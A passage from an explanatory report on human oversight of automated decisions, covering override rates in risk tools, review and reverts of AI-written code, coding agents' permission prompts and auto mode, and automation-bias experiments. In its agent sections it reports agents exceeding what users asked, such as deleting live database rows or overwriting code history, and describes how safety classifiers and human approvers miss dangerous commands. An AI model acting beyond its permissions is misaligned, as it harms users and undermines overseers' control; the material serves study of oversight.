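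Counting interval cancers makes up for much of this, because doctors eventually diagnose many of the missed tumours whether or not anyone questioned the score. Researchers can therefore estimate misses without relying on complaints or overrides. The count also includes some cancers that were too small to see at screening or had not yet formed, so it is not a pure error rate. But the standard group had such cancers too, so comparing the two groups corrects for much of that problem.

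### Why some staff override more often

| System | What staff can change | Share changed | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| VioGén | Risk level, upwards only | About 5% | Needs evidence that the form does not cover |
| RisCanvi | Risk level | About 3%, on weak evidence | Staff unsure how the level arises |
| Polish profiling | Category of unemployed person | Reportedly under 1% | Restrictive rules |
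| Allegheny tool | Mandatory investigation | 34% | Supervisor's approval |

The 34% is not strictly comparable with the other figures because an Allegheny worker could decline to investigate a call without rejecting the risk estimate, whereas the European figures count changes to the level or category itself. The sites also differ in too many ways to isolate a single cause.

The most important difference is probably the information available to staff. Allegheny's tool drew on databases, and the worker had those databases plus information from a telephone call that the tool did not use. In Spain and Poland, the person reviewing the result had usually just entered the answers that produced it. That reviewer can still notice that the form left something out, but has little reason to doubt a result that follows from their own answers.

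Time also affects whether staff change a score, since looking for further evidence takes longer than accepting it. A commander in Seville told The New York Times that about 20 new cases of gender violence arrived each day, and in some places one officer works with more than 100 victims. Raising a level also commits the police to more work. De-Arteaga and colleagues say that having time to inspect the original records is one likely reason for Allegheny's better result.

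Having to justify an override does not seem to stop staff from overriding often. Allegheny required a supervisor's approval, and staff still overrode a third of the mandatory labels. The requirement may even have made overriding easier, because workers who declined to investigate shared responsibility for the decision with a supervisor.

An officer who accepts a low score can point to the software if the woman is attacked. Susana Pavlou, who co-wrote a European Union report on VioGén, told The New York Times that the algorithm "kind of absolves the police" of responsibility for assessing the situation. Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher, instead expects the system to get credit for successes and people to be blamed for failures because they did not monitor it properly. Escarraman's family won a judgment against the state in 2020 for failing to assess the risk adequately. Martínez Cristóbal,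 a legal scholar, argues that VioGén and RisCanvi have led professionals to disregard their own judgement. If staff expect more trouble for a mistaken override than for accepting a mistaken score, they have a reason to accept the score even when they doubt it.

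## AI-written code merged into shared projects

Software developers can undo a decision more easily than police officers or labour office clerks can, because their tools record every change to a program and can restore earlier versions. AI agents now write many of these changes. Developers seldom undo them, but they seldom undo changes written by people either. Both kinds often enter a program without a written comment from anyone.

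### From pull request to revert

Most teams keep a program's text files in a shared collection called a repository. Git, a widely used version control system, stores the state of the files after each recorded change, or commit. To change the program, someone usually works on a separate copy and then opens a pull request, a proposal that shows which lines the change adds, removes or alters, and explains why.

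Automated tests often run first. A reviewer then reads the change, considers what could go wrong, asks questions and decides whether the project should accept it. If the project accepts it, someone merges the pull request, which adds the change to the version everyone shares. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, describes reviewers' attention as scarce because AI means code takes less effort to write but not necessarily less effort to review.

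Merging AI-written code into a shared project formally uses ask-first approval. (An agent may also ask its user to approve individual commands earlier, while it writes the code.) In practice, people merge many changes that nobody else has read, and those merges work much like provisional actions.

A merge is provisional because Git keeps the earlier version of the code. To revert a merged change, a developer adds a new change that restores the deleted lines and deletes the added ones. The reversal rate is the share of merged changes that developers revert. There is no contest rate, because developers can revert a change without anyone filing a complaint first.

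### Refused, reverted or repaired

Developers can reject a faulty change before merging it, revert it afterwards, or keep it and fix it with a later change. Only a revert counts as a reversal, because a rejected change never took effect and a fixed one stays in the program.

Projects often refuse pull requests written by AI agents. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) reports that projects on GitHub, a code-hosting website, merged 76.8% of closed pull requests written by agents and 82.8% of those written by people. But many refusals are unrelated to faulty code. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) examined 353 refused agent pull requests and found a clear failure by the agent in only 36%. Another 31% were refused for workflow reasons, such as a duplicate proposal, and 33% had no visible reason. In *Where Do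 AI Coding Agents Fail?*, Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026) examined a similar sample of 600 and found that 38% had closed without meaningful human attention, while about one in six had failed automated checks.

Reverts are much rarer. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) compared commits by three coding agents with human commits in the same projects.

| Agent | Agent commits reverted | Human commits reverted |
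|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| Aider | 0.17% | 0.90% |
| OpenHands | 1.38% | 1.03% |

OpenHands may do worse than people because developers often use it in new projects, where they experiment more.

Developers who find a fault in a mostly useful change often fix the fault and keep the rest. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) counted such repairs by following merged pull requests in popular GitHub projects for 30 days and looking for later fixes that altered at least one of the same files. They used a language model to classify whether each fix corrected the earlier change, and checked its answers against human judgements. Over the same months, 3.68% of agent-written merges needed such a fix, compared with 2.34% of human-written ones. Within the same repositories, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agent-written merges, with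 a 95% confidence interval from 1.10 to 2.39. The direction of the difference is therefore fairly well supported, but its size is uncertain.

The two studies cover different projects and mostly different agents, but they suggest that developers repair agent-written code several times as often as they revert it. A revert rate therefore leaves out most of the errors that developers find and all undetected ones.

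When merged code written by an agent needed a fix, the same agent opened the fix 70% of the time and a person did so 27% of the time. A user may have found the fault and told the agent to fix it, so the 70% figure does not mean that agents usually notice their own mistakes.

Some other measures favour agents. *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (2026) found potential breaking changes, which could stop other software from working with the program, in 3.45% of agent patches and 7.40% of human patches. However, some breaking changes are deliberate, and people may give agents safer tasks.

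Khosravani and Mockus also looked at the last commit to a file before a human bug fix. Agents made a smaller share of these commits than of all commits. But this test counts only fixes that people wrote, so if agents make most of the repairs to agent-written code, it misses most of those repairs. Khosravani and Mockus consider the test their weakest evidence on quality because their data lacked many recent commits.

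### Why reverting gets harder with time

Suppose an agent changes a shop's software so that it stores prices in cents instead of euros. A developer can revert the change with one command an hour later. But after a month, colleagues may have written invoicing and tax-reporting code that reads prices in cents, and reverting only the original change would make the amounts wrong by a factor of a hundred. The developer would then have to rewrite the later code too, or keep the change and fix whatever was wrong with it.

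*Decentralized Collaborative Knowledge Management using Git* (2018), which applies Git to shared knowledge bases, describes how to revert a commit. Reverting the latest commit applies its inverse. If other commits have followed, the system must merge the inverse with the current version, and the two may conflict. Git reports a conflict when later work has changed the same lines. It would not detect that invoice code in another file now expects amounts in cents, so the revert could go through without a warning.

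Few studies have directly measured how long developers take to revert code, and the best ones predate AI agents. *Impact of Tool Support in Patch Construction* (2018) examined patches to Linux. Developers had reverted 2.81% of ordinary hand-written patches, after a median of 60 days. The median was 250 days for patches that responded to warnings from bug-finding tools and 20 days for patches generated from standard fix patterns.

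The studies of agent-written code count reverts but don't report how long after merging they happened. The nearest figure comes from Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, who tracked repairs for 30 days and found that half of them came in the first week. More than half of the reverts of ordinary Linux patches came after 30 days. Companies that put new code into service within days may find faults sooner than Linux developers do, but a low revert rate for recent code is still partly due to there having been less time to revert it.

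### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of an unnamed mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The company set no limit on their use of commercial AI coding tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) studies the result using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

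Output per active developer doubled by April 2026, when about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work. To estimate AI's contribution, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI tools with the change among developers whose use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI tools increased output 1.46-fold. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

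Total pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled.

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
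| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

Most of the fall in human review was in reviews with written comments. Approvals without a comment stayed at about half of all pull requests. The total number of pull requests had tripled, so people still commented on more of them than before. But the share that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, which means the number of unreviewed pull requests grew roughly ninefold.

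The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly over the same period. Developers wrote more reverts after adopting AI, about 1.4 times as many at April 2026 usage levels, but their total pull requests rose faster, to about 1.8 times the earlier number.

This share counts pull requests that undo something, without identifying what they undid, so it cannot show whether developers reverted AI-written code more often than human-written code. It also understates the reversal rate when output grows quickly. Suppose developers revert 2% of all changes, always two months after merging them, and monthly output rises from 1,000 changes to 1,300 over those two months. The 20 reverts then make up only about 1.5% of the current month's changes.

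### Whether quality held or fewer people looked

He and colleagues interpret their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and there is a good argument for this. Even if nobody reviews a change, faults can come to light when programs crash or customers complain. If thinner review had let through many serious faults, at least some of them should have led to reverts.

He and colleagues also checked whether developers opened a bug fix in the same repository soon after merging AI-written code. They did so somewhat more often than after other merges, but they also opened more pull requests for new features, by a similar margin, which suggests they were busier in general and not especially busy correcting mistakes. The check is coarse because a bug fix by the same developer followed about 45% of all merges within a week, so most of these fixes probably had nothing to do with the earlier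 change. It also leaves out fixes by other developers.

Other results fit the view that errors increased and developers repaired them instead of reverting the code. Bug-fix pull requests per developer rose 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. Part of the difference may come from AI tools writing clearer titles, which make fixes easier to recognise. The additional fixes may also have dealt with old faults that nobody had time for. He and colleagues had no records from the company's issue tracker, so they could not separate old faults from new ones. If AI makes a repair easy to write, developers have less reason to revert, and the revert rate can stay flat while the error rate rises.

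Some faults also cause no trouble for a long time. A security hole won't prompt a revert or repair until someone finds it, and careful reading before the merge is one of the better chances to find it. The company's loss of commented reviews matters most for such faults.

AI reviewers may have caught some of the errors that people used to catch, but the study did not measure how many. Evidence from public projects gives little reason to think they catch many. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) found that projects merged 45% of agent pull requests on which only review bots had commented, compared with 68% of those on which only people had. Among 98 of the bot-reviewed pull requests that projects closed without merging, most had few comments about serious problems, which were identified mainly by keywords. But a pull request may attract only bots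 because no person was interested in it, so the lower merge rate is weak evidence of how many errors the bots catch.

A wave of serious, quickly visible failures at the company is unlikely. It is unknown whether its error rate stayed the same, because the amount of human scrutiny changed at the same time as the code. The company could find out by having experienced engineers re-examine a random sample of changes from before and after the mandate, without telling them which period each change came from.

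### Who reviews agent-written code on GitHub

Public projects provide a broader sample, but their review records are harder to interpret. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 agent pull requests and found no recorded review for 61.4% of them. Only AI agents had reviewed another 22.7%, and a person visibly took part in reviewing the remaining 15.9%.

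These figures depend heavily on which projects are sampled. In repositories that supplied both agent-written and human-written pull requests, people visibly took part in 30.1% of the agent-written ones and 30.8% of the human-written ones. In the remaining repositories, about 74% of agent pull requests had no recorded review. Much of the 61.4% therefore seems to come from projects with little visible review, rather than from reviewers who read human code and ignore agent code.

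In the repositories with both agent and human-written pull requests, about 26% of human comments on the agent pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, compared with under 2% on the human-written ones. Counting comments can therefore overstate how much people evaluated the code.

Counting comments can understate how much review took place. Duma and colleagues counted a pull request as unreviewed if it had no comments, but they acknowledge that a maintainer may have read the change and approved it silently. At the company that He and colleagues studied, about half of all pull requests received only a silent approval, so the same method would have counted many of them as unreviewed. However, a silent approval doesn't prove that the reviewer read the change.

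Duma and colleagues' data end in mid-2025, and practice has changed since then. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,860 repositories until February 2026. The share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12%, slightly below the 14% for human-written ones. The median time to merge an agent pull request rose from about 20 minutes to between two and three hours, although human-written ones slowed down too.

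Human review thus appears to have increased in GitHub projects while it declined at the company, possibly because the company had set a target for output but not for review. But all these studies of public projects rely on pull requests attributable to an agent, and some agents' work rarely appears in that form. Khosravani and Mockus identified about 850,000 commits by Claude Code in data up to late 2025, whereas a large public dataset of agent pull requests that ended a few months earlier contained only 5,137 from Claude Code.

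The trend also depends on who counts as a reviewer. Averaged across projects, the pull request's author was the only person in the discussion for 40.1% of merged agent pull requests and 21.5% of human-written ones. For agent-written code, this author is usually the developer who gave the agent the task. If that developer counts as an independent reviewer of the agent's work, people independently reviewed about 66% of agent pull requests, compared with 48% of human-written ones. If the agent is only the developer's tool, the developer was checking their own work, and the 66% falls to about 25%.

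Agarwal and colleagues consider both counts defensible. The developer who set the task knows what the code was supposed to do, which helps in catching errors. But if the task itself rested on a misunderstanding, that developer is in a poor position to notice, much like the Michigan investigators who accepted the averaging rule the computer used.

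## AI agents: approval prompts and undoing what an agent did

An agent has usually done a lot of work on its user's computer before its code reaches a shared project. A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop, picking a tool, reading the result and picking the next tool, often many times before it reports back. Some tools read or edit files. Others run shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer, which can install software, empty a database or upload documents to a website. Git can restore the project's files, but it cannot refill the database or make the uploaded documents private again.

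An agent can show its user a permission prompt before each edit or command, or it can act immediately and leave the user to undo any mistakes. In 2026, two makers of coding agents changed their default settings so that the agents act without a prompt more often, with software checking the riskier actions.

### What users do with permission prompts

Users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They reject 39% of the plans it presents for tasks.

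The 97% approval rate for commands does not by itself show that users are careless. If only 3% of the commands were unwanted, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%, and Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Users rejected 39% of plans, which shows that they do refuse things when they have a reason to. But a plan is easier to object to, because it describes the whole task and a user may reject it just to change a detail. The gap between 3% and 39% therefore does not measure how many bad commands users approved.

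Independent data also suggest that plans get more attention. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to publish their logs. Finishing a plan was the agent's last step in about 15% of the turns that users interrupted, but it made up only 0.1% of all tool calls.

Many users bypass some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of people using Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

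Users also supervise differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users approved everything automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns (the work an agent does between two user messages), compared with 5% for new users. Experienced users seem to have replaced some approvals with watching the agent and stepping in. Those who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

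### A dangerous command among routine ones

To measure how well people check prompts, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

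The testers refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time. An automated classifier, given the same commands, blocked 89%. The published counts allow a full comparison:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Adding the human check to the classifier would have stopped only six more commands, and 110 would have passed both.

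The testers also caught a smaller share of the dangerous commands later in a session, about 5% after 50 or more prompts compared with about 17% early on, while the classifier's rate stayed level. Fatigue or habit could easily explain the difference, but the article does not state whether the swap came at a random moment, and testers who got through more than 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the beginning.

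The task was artificial and the testers had nothing at stake. A developer whose own database is at risk would probably read more carefully, so 13.6% is likely too low for real work. Even if developers caught three times as many, they would stop about 41%, less than half the classifier's share. More seriously, Anthropic was testing its own product and has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells agents that can work longer without interruption. Its article does not list the dangerous commands, so outsiders cannot easily judge how fair the comparison was.

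The 89% figure is also for obvious dangers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier engineering article, tested the classifier on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. The classifier missed 17% of them. In most of the misses the engineers examined, it identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, one user had asked the agent to "clean up" a pull request, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the code's recorded history.

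A reviewer could catch every dangerous command by refusing everything, so the false-alarm rate matters too. In the earlier test, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. The article on the experiment does not report a false-alarm rate for the testers.

### From asking to acting

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team subscriptions, except for users who had already chosen another setting. Enterprise customers still had to switch it on. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps.

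In auto mode, Claude Code may read files and edit those in the project folder without any check, because the user can review and undo the edits through version control. These edits are provisional actions. A classifier checks most other actions, including most shell commands, before they run. Its input includes the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so that the explanations cannot influence its decision.

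When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Cursor, which also makes coding agents, has adopted a similar arrangement for new users. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak report that Cursor's classifier blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews and that users are interrupted at least once in about 7% of chats. A block may be a false alarm, and many actions never reach the classifier because other rules already allow them, so neither figure is an error rate.

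Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety software had flagged all of these sessions, which came from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded how harmful the agent's actions were and how clearly the user had asked for them. Agents caused serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, on the level of deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

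This comparison was not randomised, because users chose their own mode, and those who approved commands by hand may have been working on riskier systems. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions rather than all sessions. If the safety software flags harmless auto mode sessions more readily than harmless manual ones, the 2.4% would look low even if the two modes did equal harm overall. The result is in the same direction as the experiment's but adds little certainty about the size of the difference.

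### Inverse actions, snapshots and compensation

Letting an agent act first makes more sense if someone can undo its mistakes. Patil and colleagues argued for checking an agent's results after it acts (post-facto validation), but they did not think this suited every task. They wrote that tasting a cake is a better test than reading the recipe, but that checking the process may be better for an audit report.

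Their program, GoEX, can undo an action in two ways. The first is to run an inverse action, such as deleting a file that the agent created. A language model proposes the inverse, and GoEX records whether it worked to avoid repeating mistakes. For files, GoEX can first try the action and its inverse on a copy of the folder. Copying a whole database would be impractical, so GoEX tests database actions on a bare-bones version that a language model generates. The inverse has to match the details of the original action. If an agent sent three chat messages, deleting only the latest one leaves two in place.

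The second way is to keep the earlier version. For a database, GoEX leaves the change uncommitted until the user confirms it or rolls it back, and for files it uses Git. This gives a firmer guarantee that the change can be undone, because nobody has to work out how to reverse it. However, it slows the system down, and other users of the database may have to wait until the first user decides.

Coding agents have since built on the second approach. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes OpenDev, an agent that logs each file it creates, changes or deletes, and reverses the latest logged change when the user gives an undo command. Because the log covers only changes made through the agent's own file tools, OpenDev also takes a snapshot of the project at every step that modifies files and stores it in a hidden Git repository separate from the user's own.

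Logs and snapshots do not help to undo an action once it has affected someone else's system. The usual remedy is a compensating action, which leaves the original action in place and makes up for it as far as possible, as when a traveller cancels a booking and pays a fee. The idea comes from database research of the 1980s. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, apply it to agents and sort actions into those that change nothing, those with an exact inverse, those that can only be compensated for and those that cannot be taken back. They argue that a better model cannot remove the losses from the last two kinds, because those losses come from what has already happened. Better tools can remove them, for example by offering a cancellation function or leaving irreversible steps until the end.

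They also tested how far back an agent should go when a user changes the instructions partway through a task. Their method returns to just before the earliest action that conflicts with the new instructions and has no exact inverse. In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, its results were statistically indistinguishable in quality from those of starting again, and it discarded about a fifteenth as many completed steps.

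### Classes of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, turn this kind of sorting into rules for when an agent may act alone.

| Class | What recovery requires | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Act |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a saved earlier state, before any outsider has seen or used the changed one | Act, then notify the user |
| R2, compensable | A further action with a known and limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
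| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | Not possible | Never act without explicit authorisation |

The rule for R1 corresponds to level seven on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer acts and then tells the human what it did. R1 is the only class for which these rules recommend a provisional action without prior approval or an agreed budget.

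Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 that change anything, they classed 115 (57%) as irreversible and only 31 as R1. These ratings are drafts. When Sufi reviewed a sample with AI assistance, he agreed with the draft rating for 75 of the 148 tools he rated and put 67 in a higher class. Part of the disagreement was about whether to assume that an outsider had already seen the change.

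Irreversible actions are much rarer in actual use than in this catalogue. Anthropic had Claude classify about a million tool calls by its customers' agents, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. The catalogue counts every tool once, regardless of use, whereas nearly half of the customers' calls came from software engineering, where agents edit the same files repeatedly. Still, 0.8% is about 8,000 calls. Anthropic could not always tell whether a call had real consequences or was part of a test.

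### A deleted file, a sent email and a payment

Suppose a user asks an agent to settle a supplier's €900 bill. The agent deletes an invoice it mistakes for a duplicate, emails the supplier a confidential price list, and pays €9,000.

The invoice is the easiest to recover. If a snapshot contains it, the agent can restore an identical file. Without an earlier copy, there may be nothing to restore, and Git keeps no copy of a file that nobody has added to it. Restoring the old invoice can also overwrite a corrected one that a colleague has since saved under the same name.

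Waghmare and Sufi tested ways to undo an agent's changes to files that a second person had since edited. Restoring the original file erased the second person's work every time. A more careful method compared the original, the agent's version and the current version. When the two edits were in separate paragraphs, it removed only the agent's change. When they were on the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

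The agent can delete its own copy of the email and ask the supplier to ignore the price list, but the supplier may already have read it. Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction, while Waghmare and Sufi count it as irreversible because nobody can withdraw what an outsider has learned. The first view fits an email that gives the wrong time for a meeting, and the second fits the price list, but a rule based only on the tool, "send email", would treat both emails the same way.

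The bank may be able to cancel the payment while it is pending. Once it has settled, the user has to ask the supplier to return €8,100. Zhai and colleagues give a settled payment as an example of an irreversible action. Even if the supplier agrees, the user will have been without the money until it is returned. A company that missed its payroll in the meantime would be in much the same position as the British families whose Child Benefit arrived after the rent was due.

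If the user resets an agent to its state before a payment, the agent may pay again, because the reset removes the payment from the agent's memory but not from the bank's records. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a weakness of current systems for restoring agents. Ordinary software often prevents duplicates by attaching the same identifier to a repeated request, but an agent writes the request from scratch each time, so the identifier may not match.

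### How many systems can roll back

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep memories, permissions or unfinished tasks from one session to the next. Only 27 offered a way to roll back decisions based on faulty stored information, and none reported how often recovery succeeded or what it cost.

Some of the 27 systems can restore a stored fact, some can compensate for a half-finished task, and some can undo effects outside the system, such as a payment. These abilities differ greatly in difficulty, and Ding and colleagues judge the last to be the rarest.

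The survey includes benchmarks and background works that would not be expected to have an undo function, and it is not a census of agents. However, Ding and colleagues searched specifically for work on rollback and related topics, so their 6% is more likely to overstate than understate rollback's share of the research they were mapping. The survey shows that researchers have neglected rollback, but not how many commercial products lack an undo button.

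Even a working rollback would leave many failures unrepaired. Wang and colleagues had a language model analyse 95 failed runs by teams of agents. Restoring the agents' own state to just before the first error would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56, the restored agents would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again. An agent or a checking tool had detected a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the faulty information.

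These were failed runs, mostly on question-answering tasks, so they cannot show how often agents fail or how well rollback would deal with a deleted database. They do suggest that an undo command often needs to come with a correction, because the agent may repeat its mistake if the user only returns it to an earlier point.

### How often users undo what an agent did

No published field study appears to report what share of agents' actions users later undo. The OpenDev paper says that users rarely need to undo anything older than the last dozen or so operations, but gives no counts.

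The closest measurement comes from Baumann and colleagues, who traced the lines of code that agents wrote and checked which ones developers committed. Developers committed about 59% of the lines and deleted about 30%. The agent itself had overwritten most of the rest. In 92 of 100 deletions checked by hand, the code did not reappear in any form, so developers had seldom just moved it elsewhere.

The 30% counts lines of code rather than actions and excludes the commands an agent ran, so it is not a reversal rate. Developers may also delete code that worked, such as a temporary test. The true share of discarded work could be higher, because the data exclude sessions whose output the user abandoned entirely. The sample consists of early adopters of one logging tool, and the toolmakers' own project supplied about 16% of the sessions. The line counts cover only the 48% of sessions that Baumann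 and colleagues could match clearly to commits.

A higher survival rate does not necessarily mean better code. In sessions where agents wrote nearly all of the committed code, users kept 65% of what the agents produced, compared with 56% where people and agents wrote it together. But an automatic scanner found about three times as many new security weaknesses per line in the first group. Users in that group may have kept more of the agents' code because they examined it less, though the projects may also have differed.

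Users object to agents' work far more often than they are known to undo it. In the Claude Code sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied, users interrupted the agent or pushed back on its answer after about half of all prompts. That figure combines interruptions, requests to reverse something, corrections, and reports that the code doesn't work. A language model classified the messages, and it agreed with human judgements about which ones were pushback in only 79 of 100 test cases.

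There is very little evidence from outside programming. *Habermolt* (2026) studied AI representatives that take part in deliberations and post opinions on their users' behalf. Users could correct the representative afterwards, but 82% of the opinions never changed and most users revised nothing. Its analysis of how people used the review tools covered only 13 users and 48 actions over 22 days, and a reminder email prompted some of those actions. *Habermolt* attributes the low number of revisions to the effort involved, and suggests asking users for corrections while they are already on the platform.

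## Why reviewers agree: experiments on automation bias

Users may leave an agent's work alone because it is good or because they have not noticed its errors. Usage records rarely show which, but in experiments the researchers know which outputs are wrong and can measure how often people catch them. Many experiments have found automation bias, but in other studies people readily overrode the software, sometimes replacing a good decision with a worse one.

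In most of this research, software gives advice and a person then decides, which is closer to ask-first approval than to provisional action. The results still matter for provisional actions, because in both cases a reviewer has to recognise a wrong output.

### Errors of omission and commission

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) asked 80 students to do a simulated flight task that included watching a set of gauges. Half of the students had a computer aid that also monitored the gauges, announced important events and recommended responses. The aid was very reliable but not perfect, while the gauges were always right.

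When the aid failed to announce events, students using it responded correctly to only 59% of them, compared with 97% for students who had no aid. Missing something because the system did not point it out is an error of omission. When the aid recommended a response that the gauges contradicted, the students followed it about 65% of the time. Following a wrong output is an error of commission.

A reviewer who upholds a wrongful removal or a mistaken debt makes an error of commission. Reviewers make an error of omission when, for example, they check only what moderation software flags and so miss a threat that it didn't flag. Reversal rates exclude errors of omission because the system took no action that anyone could reverse.

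*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments of this kind and explains both errors by how people divide their attention. Someone with several tasks pays less attention to the one that a machine seems to be doing well. Usually nothing goes wrong, so the person may check even less the next time. When the machine does fail, the person may not be looking at the evidence that would reveal the failure.

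Some participants in the experiments that Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed called up all the information that contradicted the automated aid but still followed the aid, apparently without taking in what they saw. A log showing that a reviewer opened a file is therefore weak evidence that the reviewer examined it. Parasuraman and Manzey also found automation bias in both experts and novices, and concluded that training or instructions alone do not prevent it.

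### Doctors given wrong advice

A 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, takes its clearest experimental estimate of automation bias from a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues. In that study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. The researchers gave them a suggested rating for each image and said it came from a new AI product, which they had in fact simulated. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

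| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was correct | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column slightly understates the catch rate, because a reader could reject the suggestion and still choose another wrong rating. Experience helped a great deal, but even the most experienced readers misrated more than half of the images with a wrong suggestion, although such frequent errors might have put them on their guard. These percentages do not carry over to clinical work, because no patient depended on the answers and a hospital would be unlikely to keep a product that made so many mistakes.

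AI can mislead doctors even when they have studied its weaknesses and are free to ignore it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a language model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of the doctors consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician.

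The doctors given faulty advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given error-free advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The advice was faulty in only half of the cases, so the loss on those cases was probably about twice as large. This loss combines the effect of being misled with the effect of not getting the correct advice that the comparison group received. The trial had no group without advice, so it could not separate the two.

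*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) used a language model's own mistakes instead of planting any. In the study, 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 published cases with scans. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis alone, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The step-by-step version raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over working without AI, while the other two formats did not clearly improve it.

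When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw it alone gave the same diagnosis in 25% to 31% of cases, depending on whether the accompanying text was otherwise correct. Those who also saw step-by-step reasoning did so in 30% of cases, and those who saw a ranked list of five diagnoses chose the wrong one at the top in 63% to 80%. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the list looks complete, so doctors stop considering diagnoses that are not on it.

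These differences between formats are based on very few cases. GPT-4's accuracy figures imply that it was wrong on five of the 20 cases when it gave a diagnosis alone, seven with the list and four with step-by-step reasoning. It was not always wrong on the same cases. When the researchers kept only cases where the model was either right or wrong in every format, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning disappeared. Some radiologists may also have reached GPT-4's wrong diagnosis on their own.

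*Black Box Warning* describes a study outside the laboratory in which clinicians accepted a machine's incorrect diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In 10% of cases, the mistake led to unnecessary drugs. The clinicians caught about three quarters of the errors, a much better result than in the mammogram experiment, but the tasks differ too much to say why.

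### Explanations that persuade

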